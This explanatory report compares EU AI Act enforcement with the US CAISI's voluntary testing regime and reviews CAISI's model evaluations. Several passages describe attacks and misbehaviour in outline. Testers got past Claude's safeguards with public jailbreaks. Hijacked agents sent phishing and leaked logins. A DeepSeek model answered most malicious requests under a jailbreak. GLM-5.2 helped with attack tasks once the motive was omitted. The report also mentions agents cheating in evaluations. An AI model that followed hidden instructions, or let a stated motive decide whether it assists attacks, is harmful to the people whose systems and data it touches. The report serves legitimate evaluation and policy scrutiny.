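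The highest fines also apply to breaches of the Omnibus's ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. On 2 December 2026, the day the ban took effect, the Commission questioned Google, Apple and Meta about such apps on their services, but under the DSA, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The AI Act covers the makers of the apps, while the DSA can apply to the app stores and search engines where people find them.

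### How people can report a breach

The AI Office has opened three channels, which Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes:

| Channel | Who can use it | What it covers | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint tool | Anyone | AI systems that the office supervises | No |
| Whistleblower tool | People who work with a provider | Breaches involving GPAI models, or systems that the office supervises | Yes |
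| Downstream channel | Companies that build on someone else's model | Breaches of the GPAI duties | No |

The whistleblower tool may be the most valuable for frontier models, because employees can know about a skipped test or an unreported incident that no outsider could detect. Employees submit a report to a secure inbox, where they can answer follow-up questions without giving their names.

The toolmaker could complain through the downstream channel if the model company refused to explain what its model can and cannot do. The toolmaker would have to give reasons and sign the complaint, which could be risky if its product depends on that company. If the complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must hear the toolmaker's views before it closes the case.

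The Act gives members of the public no formal channel for complaints about GPAI providers. For example, a novelist who suspects that a developer ignored her copyright opt-out can't use the complaint tool, which excludes the duties of GPAI providers, or the downstream channel, which is only for companies that build AI systems. She could still write to the office or go to court over her copyright.

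### Can the office use these powers well?

In The New Indian Express, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier says the rules are "fully fit for purpose" and have already made AI companies hand over information, though he declined to give details. But Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, says the office has nowhere near enough staff for the risks. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, says the office needs far more people and technical expertise.

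A modest team can send 30 letters and read the replies, so the shortage matters more for the next step, which is testing the models. Checking whether ten developers' models can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or escape human control, would need several specialist teams, and developers release new models every few months. Without such testing, the office has to rely largely on what providers say about themselves. Uuk reports that Pour Demain and other organisations asked EU leaders in November to build the capacity to check those statements, including figures for compute use and evaluation results.

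Access may be a problem even when the office has the staff. After US export control orders, it took the EU months to test Anthropic's model Mythos, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. Article 92 gives the Commission a right of access, but a company could hardly comply if US law forbade it.

Politics could also hold the office back. Most of the leading developers are American, and President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, as Soares reported in July. The same EU official said the bloc might think twice before using its full powers against American firms, because Europe depends on their technology. This is one person's view, but it is plausible, because a threat to withdraw a model from the market is less convincing if European businesses can't easily replace it.

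Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament argue that the current rules do not cover research and testing. Regnier replies that the Commission can act from the testing phase onwards if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU market, for example through a cyberattack.

The office's pace so far is not a strong reason to criticize it. Campaigners had urged the Commission to use its powers early, and it sent its first requests within weeks. Under the DSA, it opened proceedings against the social network X within months of the rules taking effect, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. Proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January would roughly match that pace.

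Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects the office to issue more corrective orders than large fines in its first year. He thinks that having to stop using a system until it complies could hurt a company more than a single fine. The office would also need more expertise to issue such orders than to impose fines, because it would have to specify what a developer must change and then check that the change worked. If a company has lost track of what its own agents did, as Virkkunen suggested, the office will have to examine the model and its records itself, because another request for information will not be enough.

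## What authority does the US institute have?

CAISI can test a developer's unreleased model only if the developer agrees. Leading American developers have agreed to give it early access to their models, often with the safeguards reduced or removed. It can't delay a release or impose a fine, and no law obliges a company to act on its findings. The administration can change the institute's name, tasks and leaders without asking Congress, and has changed all three since 2025.

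### An office created without a law

NIST, the institute's parent agency, has statutory duties on AI under two laws listed in its *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions*. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 directs NIST to write a framework for managing AI risks and to support technical standards. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 adds research and test facilities. These duties are to study AI and give advice, not to give developers orders. NIST's older powers over ordinary goods are similar. According to the Future of Life Institute's *National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)*, one law lets the agency "request" that manufacturers take part in voluntary product standards.

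Both AI laws predate the institute, which the Biden administration created by executive action. National Review's *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency* (2024) argued that the institute was unlawful because Congress had neither created nor funded it. It also objected that AI companies were lobbying to make the institute permanent and would capture their regulator.

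The legal objection would be serious if CAISI gave orders, but it is weaker because CAISI tests models with their owners' consent, and NIST's existing laws already cover research and testing. No other agency had the power to give such orders either, at least in June 2025, when the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that Congress had passed no law establishing broad authority to regulate AI.

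The Commerce Department, which contains NIST, has strong power over developers through export controls, but CAISI doesn't decide when to use it. In June 2026, the department barred Anthropic from giving foreign users access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its strongest models, as Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reported. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restrictions nearly three weeks later. CAISI seems to have tested the technology days before the order, but its evaluations had little influence on the outcome, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* in Transformer, a news outlet that covers AI policy. The article attributes the decision to a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

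### The reporting duty of 2023

Under President Biden's Executive Order 14110, developers had to notify the government when they trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and share the results of their safety tests. *US to evaluate upcoming models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, equates this threshold with a model of about a trillion parameters. A model of that size would reach 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion training tokens, by the formula used for the EU threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is well above the EU threshold but would have been below the American one.

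Developers had to report to the government and share the results of their own tests, but they did not need approval to train or release a model. The order did not give the institute a right to run tests itself.

The duty ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Three days later, he ordered agencies to review their actions under the revoked order and look for obstacles to his new policy. Under his June 2026 order, the government again seeks early information about the most capable models, but companies can choose whether to provide it. Under these federal arrangements, the US government may learn of a training run only if the company discloses it voluntarily, even when the company must notify the EU of the same run.

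### How the mission changed

The 2023 order also set out what NIST should do about AI, and the new institute took on much of that work. In June 2025 Lutnick gave the institute its own list of tasks. The table compares NIST's summary of the order with the list on the institute's website, where "SI" has since replaced "AI".

| Subject | NIST's tasks under the 2023 order | The institute's tasks since June 2025 |
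|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | Generative AI and secure software | Measuring and improving the security of AI systems |
| Testing | Make test environments available | Lead unclassified evaluations of risks to national security |
| AI-generated content | Write guidelines and reports | None listed |
| Foreign models | None listed | Assess their capabilities, adoption, security flaws and possible backdoors |
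| International work | Take part in setting global standards | Ensure US "dominance" of standards and oppose burdensome foreign rules |
| Industry | None listed | Serve as its main point of contact in government |

Under its new list, the institute is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. This wording favours dangers that tests can show today over ones that researchers expect from future models. The EU's Code of Practice also requires developers to examine loss of control and harmful manipulation. Neither is on CAISI's list, except that the institute must look for malign foreign influence in the systems of US adversaries.

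In practice, CAISI still tests models before release, writes guidelines and works with other agencies. It has published research on how AI agents cheat in evaluations, which is relevant to whether people can control them. Paul Christiano, who formerly led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended, was still its head of AI safety in July 2026, after the institute had dropped "safety" from its name.

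### Seventeen tasks from the Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. It gave CAISI 17 tasks, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. The plan directs federal agencies and creates no duties for developers. NIST (2026) quoted several of the tasks in slides for its advisory committee:

- build and update evaluations of AI's effects on national security;
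- test Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and publish the results where appropriate;
- help write technical standards for high-security AI data centres;
- publish guidelines that let federal agencies evaluate AI systems themselves.

The plan also told NIST, CAISI's parent agency, to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. While CAISI was to check Chinese models for political bias, NIST was to revise its own guidance to suit a new government. Measuring a model's answers is a different task from setting the scope of a guide, but the instruction to NIST shows how easily an administration can change what the agency recommends.

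The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counted CAISI's model evaluations among the plan's clearer successes. But it found no public record of how agencies use the findings when they buy AI or protect critical infrastructure. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, to support evaluation before agencies buy AI. This could give CAISI influence over developers that want federal contracts, even if they can ignore its reports.

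### The agreements with developers

OpenAI and Anthropic made the first agreements in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes the May agreements as a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first.

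By then, CAISI had also renegotiated the agreements companies had made under the previous president to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The announcement does not explain which terms changed.

According to the March 2026 slides, such an agreement gives CAISI privileged access to models before and after release. CAISI shares its results with the developer in confidence, so that the company can improve its safeguards and both sides can improve their tests. The developer also waives its terms of service, which testers could otherwise violate by trying to break a chatbot's safeguards.

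According to the May announcement, developers "frequently" supply model versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The EU's Code calls for similar access.

The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. To judge whether a model could help with a serious cyberattack, testers may need to know about weaknesses the government keeps secret, and they could not safely use that knowledge on an ordinary company server.

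CAISI brings in other agencies through the *TRAINS Taskforce* (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). CAISI chairs the group, whose other members in March were the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. Their experts can take part in evaluations, so the small institute can draw on specialists in weapons, codebreaking or disease without employing them. The taskforce passes findings to national security agencies.

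The institute has separate research agreements with outside organisations, including METR, RAND and Carnegie Mellon University. These give it access to private benchmarks, which are useful because a developer can't train a model on questions it has never seen.

### What remains secret

The May announcement and the slides do not state a minimum period for testing before release, what a developer must do if CAISI finds a serious danger, or how either side can end an agreement. Outsiders can't tell whether all five companies accepted the same terms. The EU's Code, by contrast, is public and specifies how many days evaluators should normally have.

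Rozen reported for Reuters on 11 May that the Commerce Department had removed the announcement from its website within a week. The link first led to an error message and later to CAISI's own site. The department did not immediately give a reason. The text was still public because NIST's version remained available, but companies and the public could not tell whether the government's policy had changed.

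In June, White House officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the new executive order, according to unnamed Wall Street Journal sources cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI could still test models and share findings within the government. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to allow publication where possible, because open findings help other researchers (Office of Senator Budd (2026)).

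Despite the pause, CAISI later published an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and, with its British counterpart, a preliminary assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. The most likely explanation is that the White House was more willing to publish findings about foreign models, which the Action Plan specifically calls for. As a result, the public is better informed about some Chinese models than about the American models that CAISI sees before release.

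### What voluntary guidance can do

CAISI's guidance has no legal force of its own. Its main recent publications deal with how to test and monitor models:

| Document | Subject | Stage in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Making automated evaluations valid, transparent and repeatable | Draft, open for comment |
| NIST AI 800-3 | Statistical methods for interpreting results | Published |
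| NIST AI 800-4 | Monitoring AI systems after release | Published |

Suppose two companies report that their models score 80% and 82% on the same test. If the test has too few questions, the difference could be due to chance. A common statistical method would help a buyer decide whether the second model is really better, even if no law required either company to use it.

CAISI is also working on standards for AI agents, so that they act securely for their users and work with one another. A request for advice on agent security drew about 400 submissions, and in March the institute was preparing guidelines. One risk is that an agent will follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email or a job applicant has hidden in a CV.

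Voluntary standards can spread because buyers ask for them, insurers refer to them or companies prefer not to write their own. ARI's *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025), a memo from an advocacy group, credits NIST's voluntary guidelines with shaping AI frameworks at the world's largest companies. The group was arguing for more NIST funding, so it had a reason to stress the agency's influence.

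CAISI's guidance does not give companies the legal protection that a harmonised standard gives in the EU, unless another law or a contract refers to it. A company can leave out a recommendation it finds expensive.

### Money, staff and directors

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer reports that CAISI has about $15 million available in 2026, because it can also spend half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Transformer estimates that the British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. The Associated Press, which leaves out the loan, puts CAISI's funding at one-eighth of the British institute's. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

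CAISI may find it harder to recruit staff than to get money. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told Congress that people with the right skills could easily earn more in the private sector. He suggested bringing them into government for limited "tours of duty". These recruits would bring recent experience from the companies whose models CAISI tests, but they would also have ties to those companies.

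In April 2026, the Trump administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to direct CAISI, then forced him out after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic. The company was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

The reports point to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, not to a general rule against staff working on a former employer's models. Such a rule would be reasonable, because past employment can create a conflict of interest. Few people know how to test a frontier model without having worked for a company that builds one.

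Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced Burns and resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official later said his appointment had been temporary from the start, according to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, but in May NIST had called him simply CAISI's director. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. CAISI still had no permanent leader in early November, when AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office.

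### What voluntary access gains and what it risks

The best argument for the American arrangement is that it produced tests quickly. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The EU's AI Office gained its formal powers only that August, and in December it was still assessing written answers. The number of evaluations doesn't show how thorough they were, but CAISI got access to models without first having to win a legal argument.

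Consent can also make that access more useful. A developer that expects help with a security flaw has reason to point out where the flaw might be, whereas the threat of a fine would give it reason to have lawyers check every answer. Budd calls the institute's experts a trusted resource for leading AI companies, and OpenAI has urged the government to strengthen CAISI. Companies may also like the institute because they can refuse to let it examine them.

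However, developers can decline to make agreements with CAISI. Meta was not among the five developers whose agreements CAISI had announced by May 2026. The AI Act binds Meta even though it refused to sign the EU's Code, but CAISI has no equivalent authority over a developer that stays out. A company that is racing to release a model, or that suspects its own test results will look bad, has the most reason to refuse and may also most need an outside check.

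So far, the government has done more than the companies to destabilise the arrangement. The administration rewrote the institute's mission, removed a director, paused its reports and made major decisions about frontier models while making little use of its findings. In July 2026, the White House also left CAISI off the list of participants in Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software flaws, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

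Closer ties to the White House might help with some of this. Supporters told AP that such ties could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. The supporters have a point, since the institute most lacks influence. But nobody outside government can check whether the critics are right while the institute's reports on American models stay private.

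A statute could protect CAISI's existence and duties from a change of president, but companies could still refuse its tests unless the law also required them to accept. The bill that the House science committee approved in June would not require this. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, expects it to let CAISI do much the same work, a little better and on a slightly larger scale.

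## How does the US institute test models, and what has it found?

CAISI gives models questions and practical tasks, then compares their scores with those of other models. By its measurements, the best Chinese models were roughly six to eight months behind the best American ones in the first half of 2026 and were generally easier to misuse. The institute has published full reports on only two American models that it tested before release, both in 2024.

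### The joint tests of 2024

In late 2024, the institute and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. They had limited time with each model and shared their findings with the developer before the model was released.

*Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, by US AISI and UK AISI (AISI then stood for AI Safety Institute in both countries), describes four testing techniques. The testers asked the model questions with known answers. They also had it work as an agent, with software tools and a maximum number of steps. Scientists watched it work to learn what it could and couldn't do. Experts tried to *jailbreak* it, which means finding prompts that make a model answer requests it should refuse. The institutes' *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes the first three techniques but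 no jailbreaking.

The two institutes ran separate tests and compared each model with several existing ones:

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving another AI model (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
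| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

In the third row, 0% means that the model made no improvement and 100% that it matched the best human result.

Some of these gaps are small. On the American cybersecurity challenges, Claude solved 13 and the best comparison model solved 14. The o1 model solved 18, including three cryptography problems that no other model solved, but it trailed by ten points on the British tasks. Someone who saw only one of o1's results could have badly misjudged its hacking skills.

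The version of o1 that the institutes received also had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. The testers adjusted their prompts and helped it recover from errors, but warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher.

Tools also made a large difference in biology, where only the American institute published results. On multiple-choice questions about research tasks, Claude did about as well as the comparison models and, in most cases, significantly worse than human experts. When the testers gave it software for analysing biological data, it sometimes beat the experts.

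The American testers got past Claude's safeguards in most cases using publicly available jailbreaks, and the British testers also got past them routinely. The institutes noted that earlier research had found the same weakness in other AI systems, and that developers have additional ways to prevent misuse. They called all their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

### The first DeepSeek evaluation

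In September 2025, two months after the Action Plan directed CAISI to test Chinese models, the institute published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 public and private benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the results, which were poor for DeepSeek in almost every respect.

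The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on nearly all the performance tests. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

DeepSeek was also more expensive than an American model with similar performance, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The American model cost 35% less on average. DeepSeek's advertised prices were low, but according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, that advantage disappeared once CAISI counted the whole cost of finishing a task, including retries and tool use.

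DeepSeek's models did worse on security. CAISI tested *agent hijacking*, in which hidden instructions take over an agent. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on leading American models. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

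CAISI also checked how often the models repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party, and found four times as many in DeepSeek's answers as in the American models'. The underlying figures are less dramatic than that ratio. TechRepublic reports that on one set of questions, DeepSeek's V3.1 agreed with such claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

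Language mattered even more for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that CAISI tested that November. The model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, but only 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A tester who used only English would have thought it fairly uncensored. CAISI had added questions by then, so these percentages are not comparable with DeepSeek's.

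### DeepSeek V4 Pro catches up on price

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's next major model, V4 Pro, in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. It used nine benchmarks in five domains: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The table shows five of the benchmarks and the overall score that CAISI calculated for each model.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
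|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | No result | 46% |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science questions) | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| PUMaC 2024 (school mathematics competition) | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Overall score | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

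DeepSeek tied with the best American model on the mathematics competition and came close on science questions. It was more than 30 points behind on the first three benchmarks. Overall, CAISI judged it about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, released about eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own test results suggested that V4 Pro was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. The institute and DeepSeek used different tests, so they could both be right.

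The 2025 result on cost had largely reversed. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks CAISI used to compare their costs. It cost between 53% less and 41% more, depending on the benchmark.

### How CAISI turns test scores into months

CAISI measures ability across the nine tests with a method based on *item response theory*, which psychologists developed for exams. The method treats each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question, and estimates the models' ability and the tasks' difficulty together. A simple average of the nine scores would be a poor measure of ability, because an extra point on a nearly impossible test means more than one on an easy test.

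The chance that a model solves a task is:

chance of success = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. The function σ turns the difference between them into the probability that the model succeeds at the task. This probability is 50% when ability and difficulty are equal. It approaches 100% as ability rises above difficulty and zero as ability falls below it.

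Comparing two models is easier with odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In this formula, the odds equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, and the ratio between their odds depends only on their abilities. CAISI converts the abilities to a scale like the one for chess ratings, on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds:

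ratio of odds = 10^(difference in points / 400)

Take a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 800 points, solves half the time. Its odds are 1.

- *Opus 4.6* has 999 points, or 199 more. Its odds are 10^(199/400), or about 3.14, so it solves the task 3.14 / 4.14 = 76% of the time.
- *GPT-5.5* has 1260 points, or 460 more. Its odds are 10^(460/400), or about 14.1, so it solves the task 14.1 / 15.1 = 93% of the time.

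The same gap in points has a different effect on easier and harder tasks:

| Task | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10% | 26% | 61% |
| Medium | 50% | 76% | 93% |
| Easy | 90% | 97% | 99% |

A company that wants a model for routine work might hardly notice the difference between DeepSeek and GPT-5.5, but on a task near the limit of DeepSeek's ability, GPT-5.5 would succeed six times as often.

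CAISI estimated the abilities by combining results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including older ones. It gave the five domains equal weight, so mathematics did not count for more just because it had more tests. It then plotted the scores against the models' release dates and drew a trend line for each country through its frontier models, meaning those that beat every earlier model from that country. The lag is roughly the time since the American line passed the Chinese model's score.

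CAISI gives a margin of error of 28 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro. American models gained about 460 points in the roughly eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so 28 points equal about two weeks of progress. The choice of tests matters much more, since DeepSeek's own selection implied a lag of two months instead of eight.

The formula also simplifies by giving each model a single ability level for every kind of task. DeepSeek V4 Pro is eight months behind overall, but it has caught up at school mathematics and is probably more than eight months behind at hacking. Its cybersecurity score is therefore more useful than the overall lag for judging whether it could help a cybercriminal.

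### Two more Chinese models in July 2026

The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes it as probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. It was similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was about six months older, and matched the four-months-older Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity.

GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, even when testers used a jailbreak. But CAISI also gave it ten practical tasks that involved attacking software, without stating a malicious purpose, and it refused none of them. So a criminal could get help by leaving out the motive. The model also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did.

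GLM-5.2 resisted agent hijacking much better than the 2025 DeepSeek results would suggest. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, and none succeeded. Attacks that CAISI tailored to each model worked better, but GLM-5.2 still appeared to resist them for longer than other open-weight models did.

The refusal tests show only how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts, since anyone who downloads its weights can remove the safeguards.

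Later in July, CAISI and the British institute assessed the hacking skills of Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's newest model. One test was a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). GLM-5.2 reached step 11.

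Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the strongest models did so in six or seven out of ten. An attacker can often try again, so even a model that usually fails could be dangerous. But the simulated network had no staff defending it and deliberately included a route for the attack. The two institutes concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks without human help once it had access to them.

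The testers' estimate of the model's overall hacking ability is less certain than those for other models because it relies on a single benchmark, whose 41 tasks all involve exploiting flaws in the same piece of browser software. The other models took more tests, which covered more skills. The testers could run only some of their evaluations on this model because of how they had to host it.

For the comparison, the testers switched off the filters and other safeguards around the American models to measure their full ability. The public versions have these protections, so an ordinary criminal would get less help from them than the scores suggest. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the tests.

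### Can outsiders trust the comparisons?

Nobody outside CAISI can fully check the results, because some of the benchmarks are private. PortBench is CAISI's own benchmark, and CAISI also used a version of ARC-AGI-2 that few outsiders have seen. The secrecy is reasonable, since it is meant to keep the questions out of models' training data.

However, these benchmarks strongly affect DeepSeek V4 Pro's result. CTF-Archive-Diamond is the only cybersecurity benchmark among the nine, and ARC-AGI-2 is the only one for abstract reasoning, so each counts for a fifth of the total. PortBench counts for a tenth. The three tests on which DeepSeek was furthest behind therefore make up about half of the total, though the exact share differs because the full calculation also includes older benchmarks.

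This weighting may be fair, because most of the models scored above 90% on the mathematics tests, leaving little difference between them. CTF-Archive-Diamond is also public, according to CAISI's GLM-5.2 report, so the gap does not depend only on secret questions. However, DeepSeek's score on that test is weaker evidence, because CAISI ran only some of the challenges and used its statistical model to estimate the full result.

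CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't drop the ones on which DeepSeek did well. Such a set can still favour one side, but the results did not influence the choice. CAISI also repeated one of DeepSeek's own tests, GPQA-Diamond, and got the same result, which makes it unlikely that DeepSeek did badly on other tests because CAISI had set up the model wrongly.

The way a test is set up can affect scores a lot. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower until CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends. CAISI also acknowledges that it tends to measure lower scores than other testers on SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark, probably because it gives models different instructions, tools and limits. These differences matter less when comparing models that CAISI tested in the same way than when comparing CAISI's scores with a developer's.

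The cost results depend on which American model CAISI chooses for comparison. In 2025, it compared DeepSeek V3.1 with a smaller American model chosen to match its performance, and acknowledged that the comparison had limits, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. In 2026, it published its criteria, which excluded American models that did significantly worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. Only GPT-5.4 mini met them.

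These criteria are reasonable for a buyer who wants to know whether an American model can do the same work for the same money. They would be less helpful to someone choosing between DeepSeek and a stronger, more expensive model such as Opus 4.6. CAISI also compared costs only on tasks that both models solved, so the figures leave out money spent on failed attempts.

The administration has an interest in the results. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, the software developer Hartford called the evaluation a political "hit piece" and objected that there was no evidence of backdoors or spyware. He has a point about the announcement's tone, but its key findings concern hijacking, jailbreaks and misleading answers,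 which CAISI measured, and do not mention backdoors or spyware.

The later evaluations make deliberate bias against Chinese AI less likely, because the office also reported results that favored Chinese models. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was usually cheaper than its closest American rival and that GLM-5.2 withstood every public hijacking attack.

Outside estimates of the lag are fairly similar to CAISI's. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, the research group Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months between a newer GLM model and Claude Opus 5.5, while Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that open-weight models were three to six months behind the frontier. These estimates cover different models and dates, but they suggest CAISI's estimate of eight months was at the high end of a plausible range.

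It is less clear how policymakers should use such a number. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be before it could safely slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian argues that worries about China persist even though Chinese models have consistently been months behind on benchmarks.

Politics may have more influence on which results CAISI publishes. None of its 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 includes results on censorship, although the Action Plan asks for such tests. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda. He cited *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) as evidence that CAISI had stopped publishing these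 results. The omission is odd because CAISI has been accused of trying to make Chinese models look bad, and censorship was one of those models' clearest weaknesses.

### The American results that stay private

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations but had published reports on only about five rounds of testing. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* says that "some" of the evaluations tested unreleased models, so these may not have been the majority.

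Some results for American models appear in the reports on Chinese models. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, for example, Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved 66% of the hacking challenges and GLM-5.2 solved 39%. But CAISI included these figures for comparison, and readers can't learn from them whether Mythos Preview could help someone make a biological weapon, or what CAISI advised Anthropic to do about the model's hacking skills.

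The developers have revealed a little more. Anthropic explains in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that it gave the US and UK institutes early versions of the filters that protect Claude against jailbreaks. Government testers found a range of weaknesses before and after release, which helped the company strengthen its defences. OpenAI says that joint tests of its safeguards against biological misuse and of its products' security also led to improvements.

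These accounts are good evidence that the tests can be useful. But both companies were describing problems they had dealt with, and a developer has little reason to publicise a warning it ignored.

CAISI's contribution is also hard to judge. Transformer found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's report on Mythos and Fable each listed several weaknesses discovered by the British institute and none discovered by CAISI. CAISI may have found fewer problems because it has less money and fewer staff than the British institute, or it may have found problems that the government wanted to keep secret, especially if the tests took place in classified facilities.

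Without the reports, outsiders can't tell whether CAISI had enough time with a model, used the right tools, or found a serious danger, or whether the developer fixed the problem before release. If a model later helps someone carry out a cyberattack, the public won't know whether CAISI missed the risk or the company disregarded its advice. The EU's Code of Practice doesn't guarantee the public much more information, but it requires developers to explain their test results to a regulator that can act on them.

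Some secrecy is necessary because a detailed report on how to get past a model's safeguards would help attackers until the developer fixed them, and a report on biological risks could be dangerous for much longer. But the 2024 reports showed that the institute can publish scores, methods and general conclusions without such details. The British institute left out its biology results.

Senator Budd says in his letter that CAISI's public findings on DeepSeek help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. Publishing the same kind of information about American models could help businesses that use them.

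## What do the White House order and accord of 2026 ask of developers?

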